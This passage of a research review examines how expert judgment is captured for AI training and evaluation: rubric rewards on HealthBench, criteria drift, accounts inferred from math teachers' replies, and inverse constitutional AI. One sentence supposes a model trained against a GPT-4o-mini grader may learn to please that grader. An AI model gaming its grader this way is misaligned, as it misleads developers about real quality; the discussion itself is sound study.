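In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations in several ways and tested it on 1,000 others:

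| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, by ordinary fine-tuning | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria | 32.0% |
| Physician-written criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training on criteria worked far better than training on demonstrations here, but the test also graded answers against physicians' criteria. Physicians' own answers score poorly on that test, so a model that copies experts' answers is unlikely to score well. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main results, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The method also improved results on a multiple-choice science test, where this shouldn't matter, but by much less.

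Developers can combine criteria with answers that a computer can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which training with exact checks for closed problems and criteria for open questions worked better than using either alone. Criteria are most useful where a correct final answer isn't enough or doesn't exist.

### Criteria written by experts and by models

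Model-written criteria did as well as the physicians' in that experiment when the model could see a reference answer, even though the physicians' criteria should have had an advantage because the test came from the same collection. In one example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends only about 150 in the first four hours. The model's criteria require the formula, the 150 units and the reason for correcting only partly. The reference answer already contained much of the judgment, and the model turned it into a checklist.

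Gunjal and colleagues' results leave room to doubt their conclusion that such expert guidance is crucial. Criteria that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, almost the same as the 34.8% from the physicians' criteria. In their larger datasets, the "expert guidance" was also sometimes a reference answer from a stronger model.

Comparisons of individual scores are less favorable to models. *RubricRAG* (2026) graded the same responses with human-written and model-written criteria and found rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.55. A model did best when it first saw human criteria for similar questions. Compared with showing a model a few examples, fine-tuning it on human criteria made the wording of its criteria more similar to the human ones but the resulting scores less similar. *Rubricon* (2026) drafts criteria and refines them twice. Its average correlation with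 human criteria over four datasets was only 0.43, although this was the highest of the methods it compared.

Averaging is one likely explanation for why the two kinds of criteria train equally good models despite a correlation of only 0.4. Training uses thousands of conversations, so errors in different directions largely cancel out. *RubricRAG* fits this explanation, because its better methods came within 5% of the human average over the whole dataset while disagreeing about individual questions. Model-written criteria may therefore be good enough for training but a poor way to judge one answer to one patient. Averaging wouldn't, however, remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

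Other experiments compare criteria with experts' overall preferences. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts chose between answers to scholarly questions, and human judges agreed with each other 84% of the time. The best single model judge agreed with the human judges about 71% of the time without criteria and 74% with criteria. The criteria closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the model's agreement with humans and humans' agreement with each other, so the experts' preferences probably depended on more than the criteria covered.

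*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had three experts assess each of 100 samples of research plans. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority's overall preference 75% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet only 50%, so the choice of judge can matter more than the criteria. On single criteria, the models were too strict. They agreed with 89% to 98% of the violations experts found, but they also reported violations where experts saw none. The experts probably gave credit for partly meeting a criterion, and its wording didn't specify how much was enough.

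### Criteria that change during grading

All these comparisons treat the expert's criteria as fixed. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people change their criteria as they grade. Their nine participants, who built products with language models for a living, were asked to write tests for a model that picked out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. A program called EvalGen suggested criteria, collected participants' ratings of outputs as good or bad, and chose automatic checks that matched those ratings.

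Participants needed criteria to grade, but they found out what their criteria were only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. As people read more outputs, they added criteria and redefined old ones, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The nurse might begin with "warns about breathlessness", then read ten replies that give this warning in terrifying language and add "doesn't frighten the patient", a criterion people are unlikely to think of before seeing such replies.

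Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this very useful. One discovered rules that weren't in the model's instructions. A third participant, who started with criteria, said afterwards that the program should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Eight of the nine participants liked the suggested criteria, and one said they cured "writer's block". But on average, participants rated how well the finished checks matched their own grades at only 3.8 out of 7.

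In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues chose the criteria themselves and compared the resulting checks with those of a fully automatic system. For product descriptions, their 4 checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while the automatic system's 9 caught 49%, with the same rate of false alarms. For summaries of calls between doctors and patients, both sets caught only 33%.

The evidence for drift comes from nine volunteers who spent up to 40 minutes on a task that most of them hadn't chosen. An experienced physician has seen thousands of patients and should have more settled views, but may have read very few chatbot replies, and each new model can fail in new ways. The training experiments offer some support for this concern. Removing the model-written pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write because the writer has to foresee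 how a model will fail.

Criteria drift is a serious problem for any plan to collect the rules first and the examples later. If a physician writes criteria in January and labels responses in February, the labels will reflect whatever the physician learned in between. If the labels conflict with the criteria because the physician changed their mind, a developer may wrongly conclude that the criteria were incomplete or that the model misread them. Collecting the examples first doesn't solve this, because the physician's criteria won't have settled when they label the earliest ones.

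Alternating between grading and writing criteria is safer. The physician grades a small batch, drafts criteria, applies them to a new batch, revises them and regrades the old one, repeating this until a new batch leads to no further changes. The developer should freeze the criteria and collect the labels for the final test only after that. PUFF's engineers worked in much the same way.

Even settled criteria can go out of date. HealthBench's physicians wrote theirs by May 2025, so they could not have seen responses from GPT-6 Astra. Criteria go out of date faster when they are used as a reward, because training changes the model's responses. A developer therefore needs to show experts new responses during training and let them revise the criteria.

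## Math tutors: experts' own account against one inferred from their replies

Grading criteria can contain only what physicians can put into words. When experts leave a record of their work, a language model can use it to write out their rules. Cho and colleagues tried this with math teachers and compared the result with an account teachers had given in interviews, much as the soybean experiment compared induced rules with stated ones.

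### How the teachers described their decisions

The interviews come from an earlier project by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, which used chat records from a company whose novice tutors taught math to children in first to fifth grade. The project collected 700 examples of a tutor answering a pupil's mistake, and experienced teachers wrote a better reply to each. In one example, the tutor asked how many cookies Mike has left if he has 4 and eats 3, and the pupil said 10. The tutor called this a good try and awarded a point. The teacher also praised the attempt, but then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

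Four math teachers, three of whom had taught for more than eight years, helped to describe how experts decide on such replies. Two of them rewrote tutors' replies to make them more useful and caring, and met the researchers every week to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. This was a form of CTA, like the surgeons' interviews, and it produced three decisions:

1. *Infer the type of error.* The seven options include a guess, a misread question, a careless slip and the right idea not quite carried through.
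2. *Determine the strategy.* The eleven options include explaining a concept, giving a hint, simplifying the question and encouraging the student.
3. *Identify the intention.* The eleven options include diagnosing the mistake, motivating the student and getting the student to elaborate.

The other two teachers then tried the three steps on new conversations and had no trouble using them.

### How GPT-4o described them

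Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, each with the novice's reply and a teacher's, and asked it to extract the teachers' thinking as a series of decisions. They did this ten times. The version they later showed to novices has eight steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the student's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give a corrective example, encourage another attempt, check understanding, and end with positive reinforcement.

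Suppose a pupil is asked for 6 × 9 + 2 and answers 99. The cause of the error isn't clear, since adding before multiplying would give 66. A tutor using the teachers' account might decide that the pupil guessed, and simplify the question to hint at the mistake by asking "What is 6 times 9 on its own?" A tutor using the inferred account would more likely write "Good try! Remember that we multiply before we add. What is 6 times 9?"

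The teachers' account lists strategies to choose from but doesn't specify which one suits which error. The account inferred from their replies sets most of the choices in advance, the same way for every pupil.

### Five kinds of guidance

Cho and colleagues compared these two accounts with three other conditions. The first had no guidance. In the second, GPT-4o wrote an "unaided" account of how expert teachers think, without seeing any conversations. In the third, GPT-4o saw the conversations but had to fit its account into three steps, as the teachers' account did.

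In Study 1, GPT-4o replied to pupils' mistakes in 122 new conversations under each condition. It also graded the replies from 0 to 10 on usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. The overall score was the average of these three grades.

Study 2 had 456 people who had never tutored math each reply to five mistakes. Before replying, the groups given guidance read one of the accounts, three examples of teachers' replies, and notes on how the account applied to those examples. The group without guidance saw only the examples. GPT-4o graded the participants' replies on usefulness and caring, and Cho and colleagues compared each score with the score of a teacher's reply to the same mistake.

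| Guidance | Study 1: points above GPT-4o with no guidance | Study 2: points by which novices fell short of teachers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Teachers' account | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's unaided account | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Inferred account | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| Inferred account in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The inferred account beat the teachers' account by 0.246 points in Study 1 and narrowed the novices' gap by a further 0.517 points in Study 2. Both differences are statistically significant. The three-step format lowered the score by only 0.09 points in Study 1, but with that drop the lead over the teachers' account was no longer significant. In Study 2, the format eliminated the lead. The unaided account did about as well as the teachers' account in both studies.

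Novices who had read the inferred account scored about the same as the teachers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78 points above the teachers to 0.61 below, so this doesn't establish that the two groups were equally good. The condition a novice was in explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap, and most of the rest presumably depended on the person and the mistake.

Every account helped in Study 1 partly because GPT-4o, without one, tends to solve the problem for the pupil, and the grading instructions defined a useful reply as one that doesn't simply give the answer. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024), people annotated replies to 60 conversations from the same collection. GPT-4, an older model, also gave away the answer in about three quarters of its replies, compared with about a tenth of the teachers' replies.

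### Where the extra points came from

In Study 1, the inferred account led by 0.448 points on caring, 0.170 on usefulness and 0.119 on sounding human. Its overall lead was the average of these three differences, so caring accounted for about 60% of it. The difference in usefulness was not quite significant. In Study 2, novices with the inferred account gained 0.818 points on caring relative to those with the teachers' account, and there was again no significant difference in usefulness.

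The wording of the accounts explains this fairly well. Two of the eight inferred steps are about encouragement, and one of them is to begin the reply by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which anybody can do. In the teachers' account, encouragement is one of eleven strategies and motivation is one of eleven intentions. The three-step inferred account has no step for either. The unaided account has steps on confidence and tone, but they are vaguer and come near the end. About 60% of replies from novices with the inferred account opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% from those with the unaided account.

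Opening with praise is not unique to expert teachers. The company's novice tutors already did it, and Wang and colleagues located pupils' mistakes by searching the tutors' messages for phrases such as "good try" and "effort". In the cookie example, both replies praised the attempt, and the teacher's was better because of what followed the praise.

The teachers may have left praise out as a separate step because the researchers had already asked them for caring replies. When Wang and colleagues gave the three steps to language models, their prompts also asked for a reply that was "useful and caring". Cho and colleagues used the steps without that request, which had always accompanied them before, and the teachers' account then did worse than the inferred one, mainly on caring.

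More praise probably doesn't mean better teaching either. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of a tool, based on the teachers' three steps, that suggests replies to tutors during lessons. The paper classes "That's a good try!" as a low-quality reply because it isn't specific to what the pupil did. The trial included 783 tutors and about 1,000 pupils. Tutors with the tool used generic praise less and asked pupils to explain their thinking more. Their pupils passed the end-of-lesson test in 66% of sessions, against 62% for the other tutors' pupils, and rated their tutors no less caring.

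The gain was larger, from 56% to 65%, for tutors the company had rated lowest. Year-end test scores didn't improve significantly, but the trial lasted only two months and most pupils had little contact with tutors who had the tool. The trial tested the whole tool rather than the three steps alone, so it can't show which account is better, but it does show that a tool that includes the teachers' account can help children learn. Cho and colleagues did not test any of their accounts with pupils.

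### GPT-4o as the grader

GPT-4o wrote the accounts, wrote the replies in Study 1 and graded everything. It scored its own replies under the inferred account 0.675 points above the teachers' replies, and scored the teachers' replies about level with its own unguided ones. Human teachers had earlier reached a very different verdict on GPT-4. In a blind test by Wang and colleagues, they compared each new reply with the novice tutor's original, on a scale from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better):

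| Source of the reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Experienced teachers | 1.02 |
| GPT-4, making the three decisions itself | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, given the teachers' decisions | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, no decisions | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, given random decisions | 0.26 |

The two results don't directly contradict each other, because GPT-4o is a later model and Wang and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one sentence. But GPT-4o's own grades are weak evidence that its replies were better than the teachers'. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that model graders tend to favor their own outputs and those of related models. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) lists a preference for longer outputs among model graders' known biases, and the teachers' replies in Maurya and colleagues' sample averaged 75 characters, against 119 for GPT-4. GPT-4o's replies may still have been better, since most educators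 in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) rated a model's tutoring above that of human tutors in a blind, text-only comparison.

The comparison between accounts is less vulnerable to possible bias from GPT-4o as grader. GPT-4o wrote the replies under both accounts in Study 1, and novices wrote all of them in Study 2, so any preference GPT-4o has for its own style should affect both accounts' scores about equally. It might still grade replies higher when they follow advice it wrote, but then its unaided account should have benefited too, and that account did no better than the teachers'. The main results also held when xAI's Grok 4 Fast graded the same replies.

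Cho and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's grades with human ratings, a check that was needed because two smaller model graders had agreed poorly with human annotators in Maurya and colleagues' study. Eight math tutors, averaging 35 months' experience, rated 40 replies. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness, so people would probably notice the extra warmth that the inferred account produced. But the 40 replies came from seven sources, about six each, which is far too few to show whether tutors would prefer one account to the other or rank GPT-4o above the teachers.

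### Whether the model uncovered tacit knowledge

Cho and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o extracted knowledge the teachers had but couldn't articulate, which would confirm Polanyi's Paradox. That conclusion holds only if the teachers were unable to state what the inferred account contains and GPT-4o got it from the teachers' replies.

There is little evidence that the teachers were unable to state the rule "Begin by acknowledging the student's effort", which is easy to put into words and which other people have expressed. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies using two sets of general tutoring tips, each from a US college. One set includes the advice "Show you care". Neither set scored significantly below the inferred account overall. People can evidently write guidance that does well on this test, so the teachers' account probably scored lower more because of how it was written than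 because of a limit on what experts can say.

The teachers' account was also very compressed. Wang and colleagues defined each type of error and gave examples of the strategies, but Cho and colleagues' version kept only the names. It also left out how teachers choose between the alternatives, which a CTA interview normally asks about. Replacing the teachers' decisions with random ones lowered GPT-4's rating from 0.83 to 0.26, so these choices matter a great deal. Most of the teachers' tacit judgment presumably lies in matching the strategy to the pupil, and the inferred script contains hardly more of that than the list of names does. Cho and colleagues call the teachers' account the "human best effort", but teachers could do better by writing a guide for novices, seeing where the novices' replies go wrong, and revising it.

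The evidence that GPT-4o learned something from the replies is stronger. The inferred account beat the unaided one by 0.284 points in Study 1. It also beat both sets of general tips on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so it probably contains something specific to correcting math mistakes. Tips for writing tutors did worse overall, by 0.59 and 0.26 points, and swapping in mathematical terms ("problem-solving" for "writing") closed only part of the gap. So advice does not do equally well just because it looks sensible.

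Cho and colleagues also varied the number of conversations that GPT-4o saw. With one to three, its account led to replies that scored near or below the teachers', and lower than replies based on the account it wrote after seeing none. With more conversations, scores rose and then leveled off. They take this as a sign that the model was learning how teachers decide and not just copying their style. But a model would also need several examples to pick up a style, so the results fit both explanations.

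When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did every step, the inferred account again beat the teachers' account. But the three model-written accounts didn't differ significantly from one another, so reading the teachers' replies made no detectable difference to these newer models. They may already have known enough about tutoring, or they may have seen Wang and colleagues' 2023 work in training. With the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the teachers' account beat every model-written one. That model also graded its own replies, so the failure could lie in the accounts, the replies or the grades.

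Cho and colleagues measured the quality of the replies, but a guide can improve replies without describing how the teachers think. Wang and colleagues' data allow a more direct test because they record which error, strategy and intention the teacher chose in each conversation. Researchers could give each account to a new reader and measure how often the reader chooses the same strategy as the teacher in held-out conversations.

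### Procedures written without an expert

Developers may still need experts for other kinds of work, even though GPT-4o's unaided account matched the teachers'. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested AI agents on varied tasks, with and without written procedures. Procedures curated by people raised the success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points. When models wrote their own procedures beforehand, the success rate fell 8 to 12 points below that of agents with no procedure.

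Tutoring is probably an easier case because there is a lot of published advice on correcting a child kindly, and models are trained on much of it. SkillsBench includes tasks in finance and industrial work, where a procedure may depend on details that weren't in the model's training data. It also tests whether the agent completed the task, whereas a grader of tutoring replies may reward anything that sounds like good teaching.

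Models can do better when they revise their procedures. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that optimizes procedures automatically. It scored 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-curated procedures and 42.9% for ones that models simply wrote for themselves. Human-curated procedures still did better in some fields, including finance (37.8% against 26.7%) and cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%).

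## Turning labels and preferences into written principles

GPT-4o inferred its account of tutoring from demonstrations, which contain a teacher's full reply. A label or preference pair contains much less information, but developers have far more of them because companies collect thousands of preference pairs to train chatbots. If a model could turn these labels and preferences into written principles, people could read and correct the standard a chatbot is learning.

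Methods for turning labels and preferences into principles have a language model read cases with their verdicts and write a rule that would explain the verdicts. From 30 messages that the nurse labeled, for example, it might infer "urgent if the patient reports pain near a recent operation". A model then applies the rule to unseen cases, and the developer measures how often its verdicts match the expert's.

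The program that diagnosed soybean diseases did much the same, but it could only combine features that a specialist had listed, whereas a language model can propose any condition it can put into words. But another model then has to interpret those words, and its own biases affect how it does so.

### From preference pairs to a constitution

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, applied the procedure to preference pairs. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (the constitution) and a model judges responses by it. The inverse problem starts from the judgments and looks for a list c, of at most n principles, that maximizes

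agreement(p, p_M(c))

Here p stands for the original preferences and p_M(c) for the choices of a language model M that judges the same pairs by the list c. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. The search has four stages:

1. *Generate.* A model sees one pair and its verdict, and proposes several principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
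2. *Cluster.* A program groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one from each group.
3. *Test.* A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. For each pair, it votes for one of the responses or marks the principle as irrelevant.
4. *Select.* The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

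The ranking favors broad principles. A principle that gets 40 pairs right and 20 wrong scores 20, while one that applies to only 12 pairs and gets them all right scores 12. So the method tends to discard accurate rules for unusual cases.

Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on preferences they made up from known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. From 30 pairs, the method often found principles close to the true ones. They then tested it on AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. A list of principles inferred from 65 pairs did not improve GPT-4o's agreement with people on 65 other pairs, because GPT-4o already shared most of their preferences.

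To remove that advantage, they reversed every verdict. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed preferences without a list and 66% with an inferred one. The improvement must have come from the list, but a single principle such as "choose the less helpful answer" could account for much of it.

The method seems more useful for finding preferences that nobody would write down on purpose. When Findeis and colleagues tested candidate principles on about 13,000 preferences, "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to about 97% of the pairs in two large collections and predicted the preferred response 57% to 58% of the time. In AlpacaEval, a principle favoring numbered lists applied to only 12% of pairs, but people chose the response with the numbered list in 73% of those. A developer who reads a list of these principles can decide whether a chatbot should learn to write overly long responses.

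### Two constitutions with the same accuracy

Two of the method's inventors later co-wrote a critique of it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran the method separately with DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini on PRISM, the chatbot ratings that Chen and colleagues compared with people's stated priorities. On unseen pairs, DeepSeek's constitution matched people's choices 65.7% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's matched them 66.0% of the time.

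The two constitutions have little in common. DeepSeek's favors responses that focus on relationships, show understanding of the user's concern and stay in character. GPT-4o-mini's favors responses that invite the user to say more, give detailed cleaning steps and offer advice on managing cash flow. Clifford and colleagues chose this pair of runs because their accuracies matched, so the example shows that constitutions with matching accuracy can differ this much, but not how often they do.

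Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar principles. Each constitution was wrong on about 34% of the pairs, so the two could disagree with each other on up to about 68% of them if they were wrong on different pairs.

Features of a response also tend to occur together, as pain and swelling do in patients' messages. A longer answer usually has more detail, more examples and more complete arguments, so a principle about any one of these features will predict much the same choices. If the features always occurred together in the data, even a principle that predicted every choice correctly wouldn't show which one people cared about.

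The model that applies the constitution also relies on its own preferences. Half of DeepSeek's principles applied to no more than about 2% of the training pairs, and half of GPT-4o-mini's to no more than about 7%, so a narrow principle, such as advice about cash flow, can't have decided many conversations. Some of the accuracy probably came from a few broad principles, and some from preferences the judging model already had, since GPT-4o predicted people's choices in AlpacaEval just as well without a list of principles.

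Findeis and colleagues had already warned that several constitutions might explain the same data equally well, and that none can be shown to be the annotators' actual reasoning. The same caution applies to the account that GPT-4o inferred from teachers' replies. A better test would be to find cases where rival lists of principles lead to different verdicts and ask the expert about those. If one list explains the nurse's verdicts by recent surgery and another by a worried tone, the nurse's verdict on a cheerful message about a sore calf after surgery would help decide between them. This is easy while the nurse is available, but usually impossible with an old collection of anonymous ratings.

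### A list of principles is not yet a decision rule

A constitution can contain one principle that favors the more detailed response and another that favors the shorter one, without settling which takes priority. Clifford and colleagues tested several ways of combining the same 30 principles, using both original and refined principles. A program refined the principles by discarding weak candidates early and having a model rewrite middling ones based on where they had succeeded and failed. The table gives average accuracy on unseen pairs, across three datasets and six models.

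| How the principles decide | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and judges | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A decision tree learned from the votes | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed on 73% of pairs. Two judges with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 53%. So the list constrains the outcome, but for about a quarter of the pairs it depends on how the principles are combined.

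The decision tree did worst, partly because it tests one principle at a time. This lets it easily represent an order of priority, but not a count. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number d of principles, which is 32,768 endpoints for 31 principles.

Refinement added exceptions to the principles. An original principle might favor bullet points, while a refined one favors concrete details unless the user asked for brevity. Refinement raised the language model's accuracy by only one point, but it brought the majority vote's accuracy almost up to the model's and raised agreement between the two to 78%. The written exceptions evidently covered some of what the model had already been adding when it applied the principles. Detailed exceptions similarly improved the moderation policy for Bluesky.

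The wording of a single principle also leaves room for interpretation. When two different models both classified an original principle as relevant to a pair, their judgments of which response it favored matched 72% of the time. Judgments from repeated runs of a single model matched 80.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models was therefore noise, but not all of it. A constitution that works with one model needs testing again before use with another.

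### Writing a prompt from 20 preference pairs

Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, adapted the method for people who can offer only a few preferences. A model proposes principles from about 20 pairs, a program tests and ranks them, and another model writes the best ones into a prompt. To check whether the principles captured the preferences, Krishnan and colleagues had a judge model count how many principles each response satisfied, and took the response with the higher count as the predicted winner.

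| Preferences about | Pairs tested | Judge without principles | Judge with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, some with planted bugs | 300 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| Secure and vulnerable code | 300 | 0.450 | 0.667 |
| Replies to therapy clients | 300 | 0.920 | 0.960 |
| Answers to technical questions | 300 | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Resisting common false beliefs | 44 | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Average of the five | | 0.773 | 0.806 |

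The average rose by 3.3 points only because of one dataset, the code security pairs. Without them, it falls from 0.853 to 0.841. Before it was given the principles, the judge did slightly worse than chance on those pairs, presumably because it was assessing general code quality and vulnerable code often looks fine. The principles specified what to check for. A one-sentence instruction to prefer secure code might have helped as much, so the result is weak evidence that the method can recover a subtle standard.

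Krishnan and colleagues also used the prompts to guide a model's replies, and compared these with replies from a model fine-tuned directly on up to about 1,000 preference pairs. A judge preferred the prompted replies on all seven datasets, by about 70% to 30% on average. That judge had agreed with known preferences only 60% to 70% of the time on small test samples, so the exact margin is unreliable.

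The way the principles were written up had a surprisingly large effect. In an earlier round with five datasets and a different judge, the prompted replies beat the fine-tuned model's 70% of the time when the prompt described a kind of assistant in a full paragraph, but only 47% of the time when the prompt was a numbered list. If presentation matters that much, a poor result doesn't show that the principles themselves were wrong.

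The method did badly on Anthropic's collection of preferences for helpful answers to requests of every kind. In one test, the prompt scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and fine-tuning scored 0.70. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that these preferences are too varied to fit into a short set of rules. Fine-tuning also learned a pattern in the pairs that the written principles missed. Tacit judgment would produce this result, although a longer list of principles might have captured more of the pattern.

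### Passing a known criterion between models

In all these studies of real preferences, nobody knew the true reasons behind the verdicts. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, avoided this problem by starting from a written criterion, such as "the joke ends with a surprise", and measuring how much of it survived the trip through labels and back into words:

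1. A *transmitter* model reads the criterion and labels a set of texts yes or no.
2. A *receiver* model sees 30 of the labeled texts, but not the criterion, and writes a rule that would produce the labels.
3. The transmitter applies the receiver's rule to other texts, and the researchers compare the results with its labels under the original criterion.

They measured the match with *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one set of labels reduces uncertainty about the other. The unit is the bit, the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If m is a label under the original criterion and m′ the label of the same text under the receiver's rule, then

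I(m; m′) = Σ P(a, b) × log₂( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

The sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. P(a, b) is how often the combination occurs, and P(a) × P(b) is how often it would occur if the two sets of labels were unrelated. Unrelated labels therefore give 0 bits. If half the labels in each set are yes and the two sets agree on 80% of texts, the result is

2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits

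Perfect agreement would give 1 bit of mutual information. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty in the original labels, so it is zero when the transmitter answers no to everything. A receiver that reverses every label scores as high as one that reproduces every label, but such reversals contributed only 1.3% of the total information in Spangher and colleagues' check.

The scores were low. Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, recovered an average of 0.043 bits when it played both roles on 449 criteria. If the labels were evenly split, that would correspond to agreement on about 62% of texts.

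### Three groups of criteria

The full study covered 1,270 criteria for judging jokes, stories, news pages, scientific papers and other texts. To sort them, Spangher and colleagues measured agreement between models instead of mutual information. Fourteen open models, with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, labeled texts by each criterion. The researchers calculated how closely each model's labels followed the other models' average and plotted this against the model's general ability. Their reference level was the agreement the best models reached on rules a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

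| As models improve, agreement | Criteria | Most characteristic type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off at about the reference level or above | 321 | Patterns in a short passage (34%, against 17% of other criteria) | A joke's setup and punchline |
| Keeps rising | 884 | Structure of the whole text (28% against 19%) | A coherent fictional world |
| Levels off below the reference level | 65 | Identity and social group (23% against 6%) | A comedian's distinct persona |

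Spangher and colleagues regard the first group as already conveyed, the second as possibly within reach of stronger models, and the third as limited. They connect the third group with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. This is plausible for criteria such as parody, where a reader has to know the original and the people who laugh at it. But only 15 of the group's 65 criteria (23%) are of this kind.

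The forecast for the second group is an extrapolation. For almost all of those 884 criteria, the data can't show where agreement will stop rising.

The third group is not very stable either. Its size ranged from 12 to 273 when the researchers measured the models' ability in other ways. When they split the texts in half and sorted the criteria separately on each half, only 15 of the 65 landed in the group both times. These results probably support claims about what kinds of criteria tend to level off, but not the conclusion that a particular criterion can't be put into words.

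With OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, all 65 stayed below the reference level, but so did 64 of 65 comparison criteria from the other two groups. The result is therefore not good evidence of a lasting limit. GPT-5.6 agreed less with the older models even on the rules a program can check, where it was more accurate than they were. Past a certain point, a model scores lower on this measure for interpreting a criterion better than the others do.

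Some of the humor criteria may have leveled off because the models judged them on short jokes from Reddit, which can hardly show a comedian's persona or a running gag. With longer published humor pieces, Qwen2.5-14B recovered 0.066 bits more on the limited criteria that could be measured on both kinds of text, while comparison criteria didn't improve. The limited criteria could be conveyed once the texts contained what they referred to.

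People often agree about the criteria in the third group. Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 criteria, and agreement was moderate or high for 28 of those. Annotators largely agreed on whom a dark joke targeted (kappa 0.72), but professional comedians hardly agreed on whether a joke was original (0.19). Most of the high figures came from trained coders with a detailed codebook, and many of the studies measured something only loosely similar to the criterion. Still, the coders had written instructions, so at least some of these judgments can be taught, even if a one-line definition isn't enough.

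### Whether examples add to a definition

If a definition can't convey a criterion fully, examples might supply the rest. Spangher and colleagues tested this by adding four texts to the transmitter's definition, two that the transmitter had labeled yes and two it had labeled no. The main text incorrectly describes all 449 criteria in the test as limited. According to the appendix, only 65 were limited, while 152 came from the group already conveyed and 232 from the group still rising.

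Adding examples contributed an average of 0.006 bits across Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-70B (95% interval 0.003 to 0.008). With evenly split labels, that would raise agreement by about one percentage point. The gain was nearly the same in all three groups, so the examples didn't compensate for a particular weakness of definitions in the third group. In several other models, adding examples slightly reduced recovery.

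Even this small gain may have little to do with tacit knowledge. Given only the definition, Llama-70B answered no to every text on 121 criteria. Adding the examples reduced that number to 92, apparently because two texts marked yes showed the model that yes was a possible answer. Spangher and colleagues also tried choosing the examples more carefully and having the model write its own, but neither did better than random examples with the same kind of labels.

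In another version, the receiver passed on examples in place of a rule. These are the results in bits when Llama-70B played both roles:

| What the receiver passed on | All 449 criteria | The 65 limited criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule | 0.043 | 0.076 |
| Four examples | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| All 30 examples | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| A written rule and four examples | 0.042 | 0.072 |

Rules did better than examples for both sets of criteria. The first row also weakens the claim that the 65 criteria are hard to put into words. Llama-70B recovered more information about them than about the average criterion, and almost as much as about 65 matched criteria from the other groups (0.078). Agreement on the 65 stopped rising as models improved, but a single model could describe them from labels about as well as the others.

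These tests used few examples. Showing the Qwen model 90 labeled texts instead of 30 didn't help it write better rules, but Goldberg fitted each psychologist's model to dozens or hundreds of ratings. The researchers also didn't fine-tune any model on labels for these criteria. Fine-tuning can pick up a pattern without anyone stating it, as it seems to have done with Anthropic's helpfulness preferences.

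A more basic limitation is that the transmitter, itself a model, produced the labels by following a written definition. Unlike the nurse's verdicts, these labels could reflect only the transmitter's own reading of that definition, so the examples added little when the transmitter later read them alongside it.

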